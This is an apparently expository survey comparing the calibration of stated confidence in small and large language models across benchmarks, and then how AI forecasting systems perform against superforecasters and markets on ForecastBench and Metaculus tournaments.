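The confidence of small and large models is easiest to compare on questions with known answers. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, did this with four Anthropic base models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters. They labelled the possible answers (A), (B), (C) and so on, and took the probability the model gave each letter as its confidence. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, calibration improved with model size, and improved again when the prompt contained solved examples. Tasks the models answered more accurately did not show better calibration, so the improvement wasn't a by-product of accuracy. Calibration did depend on the question format, and both calibration and accuracy fell when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

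Kadavath and colleagues also had models write an answer and then give the probability that it was true. Larger models were better at this self-checking, which appeared to improve faster with size than answering did.

The evidence from GPT-4 a year later was mixed. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) compared it with GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When GPT-4 gave its chosen option a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability. But OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed that training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) suggests this may be because the reward models that stand in for human raters score confident answers higher. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on average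 on multiple-choice exam questions before and after this training.

Most later comparisons use verbalised confidence, since many companies don't reveal token probabilities. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) reviews this work. In some tests, the stated confidence of post-trained chat models was better calibrated than their token probabilities. But across providers and prompts, stated confidence was too high and a poor guide to whether an individual answer was correct.

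### Larger models score better

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, tested 15 commercial models on 200 unpublished questions with four options each. Fifty questions described physical scenes, 50 needed exact calculation, and 50 asked for a particular word in a well-known text. The other 50 had answers that a model could not know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right, and went through the whole set three times. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would give a Brier score of 0.1875.

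Within each generation of Claude and Gemini models, the larger one scored better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.103 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.145 (lower is better). More reasoning also seemed to help GPT-5, which improved from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard effort. But it scored 0.121 at high effort, and GPT-5 Mini and Nano, at 0.131 and 0.133, did slightly better than the full model at low effort. These differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small but recent model, scored 0.367, much worse than random guessing at 25% and both older Gemini models in the test.

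These scores depend on both how often a model is right and how well its stated confidence reflects when it is right. A model that is right with frequency $a$ and always states $a$ as its confidence has a Brier score of $a(1-a)$, the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. The amount by which a model's score falls below this figure equals its resolution minus its reliability error, and measures how much its stated confidence improves on always giving its average accuracy.

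| | Accuracy | Brier | $a(1-a)$ | Gain from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.145 | 0.214 | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.207 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 |
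| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.103 |

About three quarters of Opus 4.6's lead over Sonnet 4.6 comes from its higher accuracy, and only about 0.01 comes from better use of confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same Brier score as Opus 4.6 but reaches it by answering more questions correctly. The volunteer, who had internet access and one minute per question, was less accurate than either and had the largest gain from confidence. GPT-5 Nano also has a larger gain than full GPT-5, but the scoring may overstate it. Nano failed to give a usable answer to 18.7% of the questions, more than any other model, and the researchers counted each failure as a random guess at 25% confidence.

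Some of the progress comes from better stated confidence. Sonnet 4.6 was slightly less accurate than Sonnet 4.5, yet its Brier score was 0.038 better. The comparison can't show whether its confidence improved because of greater general capability or because of training aimed at confidence.

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, found a similar overall trend with a score that punishes confident mistakes more heavily. Their Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) is the average result in the quizzes introduced in the previous section, taken over all thresholds from 0 to 1, so that always abstaining scores 0. An answer with stated confidence $s$ earns

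$$U(s) = \begin{cases} s & \text{if the answer is right} \\ s + \ln(1-s) & \text{if it is wrong} \end{cases}$$

A wrong answer at 90% confidence therefore costs 1.4 points, and one at 99% costs 3.6.

Among twelve models, the larger and more accurate ones tended to have higher BAS and lower calibration error, but results varied greatly by subject. On medical exam questions, calibration errors ranged from 3% to 14%. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that were hard for all the models, they ranged from 49% to 84%, and every model had a negative BAS, which means a user would have done better to ignore all the answers than to rely on the stated confidence.

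On competition mathematics, GPT-4o solved more problems than Mistral Small (11.7% against 5.0%) but had a worse BAS (−5.06 against −1.68), because it was much more confident when it was wrong.

### Accuracy rises towards a fixed confidence

Calibration error can fall because confidence drops, accuracy rises or both. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) separated these two effects in eleven post-trained models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which covers school science, and TruthfulQA, whose wrong options are common misconceptions.

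Accuracy rose with size in every family and calibration error mostly fell. But median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 for every model on both tests, with hardly any trend in size. The larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy had come closer to a level of confidence that small models also claimed. The Qwen2.5 family shows the pattern:

| Parameters | Accuracy, ARC | ECE, ARC | AUROC, ARC | Accuracy, TruthfulQA | ECE, TruthfulQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA |
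|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.7% | 0.497 | 0.522 | 22.4% | 0.631 | 0.477 |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 0.210 | 0.492 | 42.9% | 0.412 | 0.495 |
| 3 billion | 75.0% | 0.229 | 0.554 | 59.0% | 0.389 | 0.537 |
| 7 billion | 87.9% | 0.043 | 0.579 | 69.2% | 0.211 | 0.581 |
| 14 billion | 91.8% | 0.023 | 0.655 | 78.5% | 0.129 | 0.629 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip.

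If accuracy drives calibration, a model that is well calibrated on an easy test should become overconfident on a harder one, and this happened. Shen measured how much correction each model needed as a *temperature*, which divides the log-odds of the stated confidence. A temperature of 1 leaves the confidence unchanged, and higher values pull it towards 50%. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 needed a temperature of 0.97 on ARC and 8.94 on TruthfulQA. After correction, a stated confidence of 95% stays at about 95% on ARC but falls to 58% on TruthfulQA. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 needed 3.24 on ARC, which lowers 95% to 71%, and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, which lowers it to 51%. A user who had checked either model only on ARC's school science questions would have badly misjudged its confidence on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions.

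The SimpleQA results of Wu and colleagues suggest that the same thing happens in some larger models. When a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. Mistral's Small, Medium and Large models were right 11%, 20% and 29% of the time, with calibration errors of 83%, 69% and 64%, so their average confidence must have been about 94%, 89% and 93%. The largest model was better calibrated than the smallest almost entirely because it answered more questions correctly. The same sum gives only 67% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 71% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, although both were less accurate than Mistral Large. Average confidence therefore varied more between developers than between the sizes of Mistral's models.

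### Larger models compared at similar accuracy

If rising accuracy explains the improvement, larger models should lose their advantage once accuracy is equal. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) compared Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 12 billion and Phi-4 with 14 billion. They trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activity as input, to predict whether each answer was right, rather than asking the models to state their confidence.

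On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, the larger models had better Brier scores (lower is better). With a probe of the model's state after the answer, Llama scored 0.423 with 37% accuracy, Gemma 0.387 with 53%, and Phi-4 0.265 with 68%. Hager and colleagues then kept only the questions that all three models got right (780) or all three got wrong (656), so that each model had an accuracy of 54.3%. On these questions, the larger models had worse Brier scores.

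This is weak evidence that stated confidence is less accurate in larger models. The comparison covers only three models, each from a different company, so any difference in data or training could produce the same order. As the researchers acknowledge, the filter leaves mainly very easy and very hard questions. It also lowers Phi-4's accuracy from 68% to 54% and raises Llama's from 37%, so a model whose confidence matched its usual accuracy would look overconfident or underconfident on the filtered set.

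The probes may also favour the smaller model. The researchers trained them on easy questions, where a stronger model makes fewer mistakes for a probe to learn from. When they trained Llama's probe only on questions that Llama had answered correctly, its Brier score on another hard exam worsened from 0.54 to 0.74. The result does support the narrower conclusion that the larger models' advantage on the full exam depended on their accuracy.

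Two OpenAI models provide a comparison of stated confidence at similar accuracy, and there the larger model did better. The test was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. Scale Labs publishes its leaderboard, which includes a calibration error based on each model's stated confidence. The error is a root mean square, so large gaps count for more than they do in ECE. Scale AI reported these results in April 2025:

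| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% |

The full-sized o3 was only two points more accurate than o4-mini, but its stated confidence was 22 points lower. It was 12 points more accurate than the older o1 and 38 points less confident, so lower confidence accounts for about three quarters of the reduction in the gap between confidence and accuracy. The fixed confidence that Shen found in small models is therefore not universal. But o3 and o4-mini may differ in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that size caused o3's lower confidence.

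Calibration did not keep improving steadily as models became more capable. The encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's figures for February 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 46% and a calibration error of 50%, Claude Opus 4.6 had 34% and 46%, and GPT-5 Pro had 32% and 49%. All three were much better calibrated than four weak models on the list, which had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors between 77% and 83%. But they were worse calibrated than o3 had been ten months earlier, although they answered more questions correctly. Gemini's calibration error is about what it would get if it stated 96% confidence in every answer.

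Errors in the exam inflate these figures somewhat. The research organisation FutureHouse suggested in 2025 that about 30% of the official answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and a model that confidently gives the true answer when the official one is wrong gets a large penalty. The calibration error will also shrink as accuracy rises, even if models stay just as confident. Hager and colleagues note that the best accuracy went from below 10% to over 60% within a year of the exam's release, and at 60% a model that always claimed 95% confidence would have a calibration error of 35%, about the same as o3's.

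### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Someone deciding which answers to check needs a model whose confidence is lower when it is wrong, which AUROC measures. In Shen's experiments, AUROC rose with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from about 0.5 to between 0.63 and 0.66, but hardly changed in the Llama family. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 answered 89% of the ARC questions correctly, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its confidence was almost useless for identifying wrong answers. Its ECE was low, at 0.068, only because wrong answers were rare. Recalibration, which a later section covers, would not have helped, because a correction that keeps answers in the same order of confidence leaves AUROC unchanged.

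A higher AUROC isn't necessarily a sign of better self-knowledge. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) explains that how well a subject can tell its right answers from its wrong ones depends partly on its skill at the task. Psychologists correct for this with two measures from signal detection theory. $d'$ measures how well the subject distinguishes the possible answers, and meta-$d'$ measures, in the same units, how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The ratio meta-$d'/d'$ shows how good the confidence is for a given level of skill.

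Results with such measures don't yet show a clear effect of size. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that larger models usually do better. But most of the evidence comes from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of unknown size, and the studies used different tasks. Models with similar accuracy, or with similar ECE, can differ widely on the corrected measure. Among reasoning models, the most accurate aren't always the best at separating their right answers from their wrong ones, and in some families the smallest model does this better than the larger ones.

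In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) tested ten ways of measuring confidence on eleven models and found that the quality of the confidence estimates improved only mildly and inconsistently with model size. They also simulated a forecaster that was given the exact difficulty of each question but not the answer it was supposed to judge. It achieved an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, although it could not distinguish a right answer from a wrong answer to the same question. The models' stated confidence behaved much like this forecaster. On the two question sets reported in detail, when a model answered the same question in different ways, its confidence differed by only 0.03 to 0.07 more between answers with different meanings than between rewordings of one answer.

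A model could estimate a question's difficulty without knowing anything about itself, by learning which questions people or models generally find hard. Kadavath and colleagues tested for this with two models of similar ability but different training data. They trained a predictor to estimate from the question alone whether a model would answer correctly. The models were only slightly better at predicting their own success than each other's. More recently, *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* found no sign that a model's confidence reflects its own abilities in particular.

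A model whose stated confidence is poorly calibrated can still contain a better estimate of its accuracy. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity. The direction that carried this signal was almost unrelated to the direction that determined stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04 (1 would mean the same direction). Adjusting the stated number to match the internal signal improved calibration four- to sevenfold. This fits the reporting gap described in the previous section.

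Targeted training can bring out more of this information, but perhaps not all of it. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict whether they would answer factual questions correctly (*LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*). On questions close to the training data, the predictions tracked the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they tracked consistency, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer. A model that keeps giving the same wrong answer would therefore still predict that it will be correct.

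### Uncertainty over long texts

A model also expresses uncertainty through the variety of the text it writes. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy with its log loss. Entropy is the average of $-\ln p$ over text the model generates, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the text, and log loss is the same average over text people wrote. A model is entropy-calibrated if the two are equal. Generated text becomes incoherent when entropy is too high and repetitive when it is too low.

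Base models started with entropy close to their log loss, but it rose as they wrote more. Each odd word becomes part of the text that the model continues from, so errors build up. The researchers measured how the resulting gap changed with size in four families of models with 0.4 to 72 billion parameters, and fitted a power law

$$\text{error} \propto m^{\beta}$$

where $m$ is the size of the model, or of its training data if the two grow in proportion. For encyclopedia articles and stories, $\beta$ was near 0 in older families and about −0.13 in newer ones. At $\beta = -0.10$, a tenfold reduction in error takes $10^{10}$ times more scale, because $(10^{10})^{-0.10} = 1/10$. For computer code, $\beta$ was about −0.35 in newer families, so a factor of roughly 700 would be enough.

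Cao and colleagues attribute the difference to rare words and ideas. Ordinary prose contains so many that more training data keeps adding ones the model has seen only once, whereas code contains fewer. Post-training makes long texts more coherent, but it raises log loss as it lowers entropy, and the largest post-trained models now have too little entropy.

These exponents describe errors that accumulate over hundreds of words, so they do not apply to a model's stated confidence, which takes only a few tokens to write. A model could keep a long story coherent and still give 95% as its confidence far too often, or the reverse.

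### Which kinds of calibration improve with size

On questions with known answers, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy usually shrinks as models get larger, and in small models this is mostly because accuracy rises. The probabilities that base models give to answer letters also become better calibrated with size, though post-training can worsen that calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration does not depend noticeably on size when confidence is measured by sampling short answers from a base model. Entropy calibration on prose barely improves with size. Larger models are better at separating right answers from wrong ones in only some model families.

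A model's stated level of confidence is least closely related to its size. It differed widely between developers, between o3 and o4-mini despite their similar accuracy, and between two versions of Claude Sonnet. This suggests training choices matter more than size for this part of judgement, but comparisons between finished models can't show which choices matter.

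## Benchmarks of forecasts about real future events

A model can answer a quiz question from memory, so quizzes are a poor measure of how well it judges events whose outcome nobody knows yet. ForecastBench, which Karger and colleagues began in 2024, is the longest-running benchmark of this ability.

### How ForecastBench works

Every night, a program adds questions to a bank and checks which earlier ones now have answers. Every two weeks it draws 500 questions (1,000 in the first version), and developers have 24 hours to submit forecasts.

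Half of these are *dataset questions*, which the program generates from templates and public data series. One example is whether the Philippines will have more riots in a given month than its monthly average over the past year. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each question, for dates from one week to ten years ahead. The other half are *market questions*, such as whether a person will set foot on Mars by 2030. These come from four sites where people forecast or trade on events. For each market question, the program also records the site's own forecast, or *price*, ten days before the deadline.

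Forecasters who enter in different years answer different questions, so some could score better just because their questions were easier. Since October 2025, the leaderboard has used a *difficulty-adjusted Brier score*, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's Brier score. For market questions on the tournament leaderboard, that estimate is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the price is 40% and the event happens, the squared error is 0.36. A forecaster who said 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and an adjusted score of −0.11, while one who repeated the price has an adjusted score of 0.

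Dataset questions have no price, so the researchers fit all the scores to

$$b_{ij} = \alpha_i + \gamma_j$$

where $b_{ij}$ is forecaster $i$'s Brier score on question $j$, $\alpha_i$ measures the forecaster's error and $\gamma_j$ the question's difficulty. This links forecasters who have no questions in common, as long as other forecasters overlap with both. At the end, the researchers add the average difficulty back so that results look like ordinary Brier scores, and they give the two types of question equal weight.

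Plain models have their own *baseline leaderboard*, where they get no tools, scaffold, extra training or market prices. The *tournament leaderboard* allows all of these, and also includes plain models that the researchers run themselves with market prices in the prompt.

### Plain models up to October 2025

In the first round, in July 2024, the median forecast of 39 superforecasters scored 0.096 on 200 questions. The median of a public survey with 500 participants scored 0.121, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 after seeing the market prices. The best score by a model without those prices was 0.136, and giving models recent news articles didn't help. The gap between the best model and the superforecasters widened when Karger and colleagues added questions about combinations of two events, where the model scored 0.130 and the superforecasters 0.076. They calculated the superforecasters'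 score by treating the two events as independent, which if anything understates how well the superforecasters would have done.

By October 2025, the public median had fallen from second place to 22nd. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reported that GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model, at 0.101, while the superforecasters scored 0.081. GPT-4, released almost two years earlier, scored 0.131. The paper estimated that the best models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

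These models had basic prompts and no access to news, so scaffolds explain little of the trend. But many of them had seen the market price, and some copied it. GPT-4.5 matched the market price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. Copying hides progress, because an old model can copy as well as a new one. On market questions, the best models improved by 0.015 a year on the tournament leaderboard but by 0.036 a year on the baseline leaderboard, where they had no price to copy. On dataset questions, they improved by 0.020 a year.

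Models therefore became better forecasters without a scaffold or further training for the benchmark, though their developers may have included forecasting questions in the models' ordinary training.

### What scaffolds added

In October 2025 the researchers opened the tournament leaderboard to outside teams. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) reports that by January 2026 two outside entries were tied for first among AI systems, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. The gap was about the same in March, when Kučinskas and colleagues reported Brier Index scores of 70.6% for the superforecasters and 67.9% for the best models.

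One of the two entries came from xAI, which did little more than give an early version of its model Grok 4.20 a search tool and a Python interpreter. The model made eight forecasts for each question, and xAI averaged them. The other entry came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company that used a more elaborate scaffold. The scaffold generated sub-questions, searched for current information and collected forecasts from o3 and GPT-5. Another model then analysed the reasoning behind these forecasts and gave a final probability. If that probability differed a lot from the market price, a model reviewed the forecast and could change it.

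Cassi's entry is the better evidence that scaffolds help, because it beat the researchers' own runs of o3 and GPT-5, the models Cassi used. The review against the market price improved its score by nearly 0.01, or about seven months of progress at the October rate. Part of that gain presumably came from the traders' knowledge.

Cassi did not correct its final probabilities because it found that current models were already broadly well calibrated. This is some evidence against the prediction that calibration about future events would lag behind accuracy unless training included a proper scoring rule. But the company only remarked on this and did not publish a measurement, and combining several models' forecasts can itself reduce overconfidence.

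Bastani and colleagues described the remaining gap of 0.017 as about one year of progress, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117 and Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later. Some of that 0.015 difference comes from the scaffold, which the comparison doesn't account for. Grok had search and averaged eight forecasts, whereas the researchers ran Claude with a basic prompt.

Other estimates of the gain from scaffolds are similar. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis by the forecasting platform Metaculus, estimates that a good scaffold adds as much as about nine months of model progress. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) places general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised systems. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) found in a backtest on 287 questions that search raised every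 model's Brier Index, by 3.4 points on average, and that every model did worse than the market without search. If a scaffold adds less than a year of progress, most of the improvement since GPT-4's release in March 2023 has come from the models themselves.

The leaderboards provide much less evidence about targeted training. In July 2026, the company Torchcast held the top three places on a preliminary leaderboard of dataset questions, using a scaffold that combined commercial models with models it had trained itself. Its scores do not separate the effect of the training from that of the scaffold. In the same month, Lightning Rod reported in *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) that its small forecasting model, which runs on a single graphics chip, performed well alongside much larger models. Lightning Rod sells such models, and it had only just entered this one for future ForecastBench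 rounds.

### Parity in July 2026

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in a post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI entries on the benchmark, which it runs, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For each entry, the institute resampled the questions to estimate how often a human lead as large as the one observed would arise by chance if the two were equally accurate. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two xAI entries, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

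These p-values show that the data are compatible with equal accuracy, but they do not establish it. A test with few questions can easily miss a real difference, and p-values near 0.15 are also compatible with a modest human lead. The Forecasting Research Institute said the results fit parity better than AI superiority, because many of the margins of error overlap.

AI systems caught up on dataset questions first, in May. By July, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Such early rankings can change quickly. In March, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard, but Good Judgment found only one still ahead in April, after more questions had resolved.

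The newer result in July was that Cassi had passed the superforecasters on market questions. The institute regards these as the better test in some ways because they more often concern one-off events, while dataset questions reward looking up figures and calculating how often something has happened before, which suits language models. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replies that many market questions are not about one-off events. It cites questions about whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a forecaster can approach through sports and climate databases.

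### Comparing current systems with people from 2024

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' work, objects most strongly to the age of the human forecasts. All of them date from July 2024, and the AI systems that reached parity answered none of the same questions. The institute acknowledges that its comparison depends on extrapolation and becomes less reliable with time.

The difficulty adjustment answers part of this objection. On market questions, it measures each forecaster against the market at the time, so old forecasts can still be compared with new ones. *The Copier Line*, by the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), found that the superforecasters' Brier score in 2024 was 0.017 better than the market's, on 57 resolved questions. Cassi's was 0.022 better in 2026. The comparison is fair if markets were equally hard to beat in both years. Dominus also checked whether the mix of easy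 and hard questions had favoured the superforecasters, and correcting for it changed their score by less than 0.001.

The adjustment is weaker on dataset questions, where it relies on a chain of older models that overlap with both sides. It also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone. That assumption fails if people find it laborious to look up a long data series and models do not. In the institute's simulations, rankings by adjusted score correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for raw Brier scores. However, simulations cannot show how real people and models differ.

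Good Judgment also says that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do best in teams. According to Karger and colleagues, however, participants could see and discuss one another's forecasts from about halfway through the nine-day exercise. Still, each question had an average of only eight forecasters, while even Good Judgment's smallest commercial orders typically have at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Matching the superforecasters on ForecastBench therefore means matching a small group in a short exercise, not the best that superforecasters can do.

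Good Judgment cites outside evidence from a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions. An AI system matched but did not beat the market, and it explained some of its forecasts by pointing to market prices. Good Judgment says that its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025, they put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, while market prices implied a probability in the low 90s. One such success is weak evidence, because a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score only 0.006 worse.

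The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026 but does not appear to have reported results yet, and Alexander was still citing the July result on 19 November. A more recent comparison on shared questions comes from Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, where ten professional forecasters beat the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that was far from statistically significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

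### What a forecaster can earn by copying the market

Dominus measured how much seeing the market price helps a model by comparing pairs of runs in which the institute gave its plain models the same market questions with and without the price. Their median score on the Brier Index was 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, so the typical plain model lost accuracy by departing from it.

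Much of the models' shortfall without the price may come from what Ye and colleagues call an information gap, rather than from poor reasoning. The models knew nothing of events after their training ended, while the people setting the price could read the news.

Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market, each on at least 50 resolved questions. For each entry, it resampled the questions 2,000 times and checked whether the average adjusted score was reliably above or below the market's score of zero. With so many tests, a few entries would beat the market by luck. After Dominus corrected for this, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

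These entries were compared with a later, more accurate price than the one they were shown, although Dominus describes them as losing to that earlier price. The prompts contain a price from ten days before the deadline, while the difficulty adjustment uses the price on the deadline itself. Over 3,175 questions, the earlier price had a Brier score of 0.084 and the later one 0.077, so an entrant who copied the earlier price exactly would have fallen about 0.008 short. The institute told Dominus that it uses the later price because tournament entrants have tools that would let them look it up. Entries without tools could have scored 70.9 by copying the price in the prompt, which is a fairer standard for them. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored 70.9 or lower.

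Before the correction, only Cassi (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters (p = 0.017) convincingly beat the later price. Dominus argues that neither needs the correction, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This is reasonable for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but doubtful for Cassi. The institute had singled out Cassi because it already ranked so high, on what must have been many of the same questions.

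The adjusted scores also correct a misleading impression from the published index, which rises and falls with the average difficulty of the questions.

| Market questions | Index, April 2026 | Index, August 2026 | Adjusted score, April | Adjusted score, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 80.3 | 75.6 | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Leading AI entry | 75.8 | 76.6 | about +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Market price at the deadline | 76.3 | 72.3 | 0 | 0 |

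The superforecasters' score fell by almost five index points in four months because the average question had become harder, although their forecasts had not changed. The leading AI entry gained less than one index point, but went from roughly matching the market to being well ahead of it. The size of this improvement is uncertain, since Cassi's 95% interval in August ran from −0.040 to −0.006, which easily includes the superforecasters' score.

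It is hard to tell which forecasters copied the market price. Dominus found 77 sets of forecasts that correlated above 0.95 with the price, but independent forecasters can also agree closely. About half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, where most informed people would give similar answers. The superforecasters had seen the prices too, and one wrote that the current price of 36% seemed about right, so copying doesn't make the comparison between people and AI systems unfair. But because including the price in the prompt can add about 16 points to a model's index, a market score has to be read as a distance from the price.

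### Accuracy, capability and release date

In the first round of ForecastBench, Karger and colleagues found that models tended to have lower (better) Brier scores if they ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers ($r = -0.68$), or if they had been trained with more compute ($r = -0.67$). Each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a Brier score about 0.03 lower. Extrapolating this trend, the researchers estimated that models would match the superforecasters' score at $6.5 \times 10^{26}$ operations of training compute, but the 95% interval, from about $10^{26}$ to $9 \times 10^{28}$, is too wide for the estimate to be much use as a prediction.

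*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, correlating models' ranks on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their ranks on three forecasting benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Models | Correlation with capability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.88 |
| FutureEval (Metaculus) | 18 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.00 |

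Prophet Arena scores forecasts of more than 1,300 events from the prediction market Kalshi. On all three benchmarks, the more capable models tended to forecast better. ForecastBench has the weakest relation to capability and also agrees less with the other two benchmarks (0.77 and 0.60) than they agree with each other (0.86). This may be because the 17 models' scores on ForecastBench were close together, between 54.6 and 61.1, so small errors could change their order. Differences in which models each benchmark covers do not seem to explain it.

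Model size alone predicts forecasting performance less well than an index of capability does. On FOReCAst, a set of forecasting questions from 2025, larger models did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

A correlation between release date and accuracy helps people choose a forecasting system, because it means newer systems usually do better on questions like these. It is much weaker evidence that general capability causes the improvement, since newer models also know more recent news and may have had better scaffolds or undisclosed training on forecasts.

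Some of these explanations can be tested separately. Fresher news cannot explain the results in the simulated-world version of ForecastBench, where every model reads the same report on an invented world and accuracy correlated at 0.86 with capability. The baseline leaderboard excludes scaffolds, but the institute told Dominus that it plans to retire that leaderboard. Bastani and colleagues also expected the distinction between the two leaderboards to become less clear as models begin to search for information, including market prices, without being told to. Neither the simulated world nor the baseline leaderboard can detect undisclosed training on forecasts.

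Another limitation of the yearly rates of improvement is that they describe state-of-the-art models. A new model that forecasts worse than its predecessor does not lower the best score so far, so the trend could look the same whether nearly every new model improved or only a few did.

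## Tournaments between AI systems and professional forecasters

ForecastBench has to compare today's AI systems with human forecasts from 2024, but in Metaculus's tournaments, AI systems and professional forecasters answer the same questions within the same few days. Metaculus has run these tournaments since the summer of 2024 and now calls the project FutureEval.

### How the tournaments work

In these tournaments, developers enter *bots*, programs that research a question and submit a forecast. In spring 2026, Metaculus scored 173 bots on 297 questions that resolved between January and May. Outside developers, many of them hobbyists, built 111 of the bots and competed for $50,000. Just over half of the questions were yes/no, such as whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing before 15 March. The rest were either numeric, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first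 quarter, or multiple choice.

Metaculus ran the remaining bots itself and kept them simple. Each of these *plain bots* generally searches for news, gives a language model a prompt of about 30 lines, collects five forecasts and combines them. Nearly all of them use the same prompt, so differences between them come mostly from their language models.

Ten professionals, whom Metaculus picked for their record on its site, forecast 99 of the same questions. They had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the professionals' forecasts, but they could look up similar questions on prediction markets.

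Metaculus ranks forecasters by their *peer score*. On a yes/no question it is

$$\text{peer score} = 100 \times \ln\frac{p}{g}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and $g$ is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the other forecasters gave it. Average accuracy earns 0. The score adjusts for the difficulty of the question, but it also depends on the opposition, so a bot that never changes will score lower as its rivals improve.

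A *head-to-head score* replaces $g$ with a single opponent's probability. Suppose the bots give an event 70% and the professionals give it 80%. The bots score $100\ln(0.7/0.8) \approx -13$ if the event happens and $100\ln(0.3/0.2) \approx +41$ if it doesn't.

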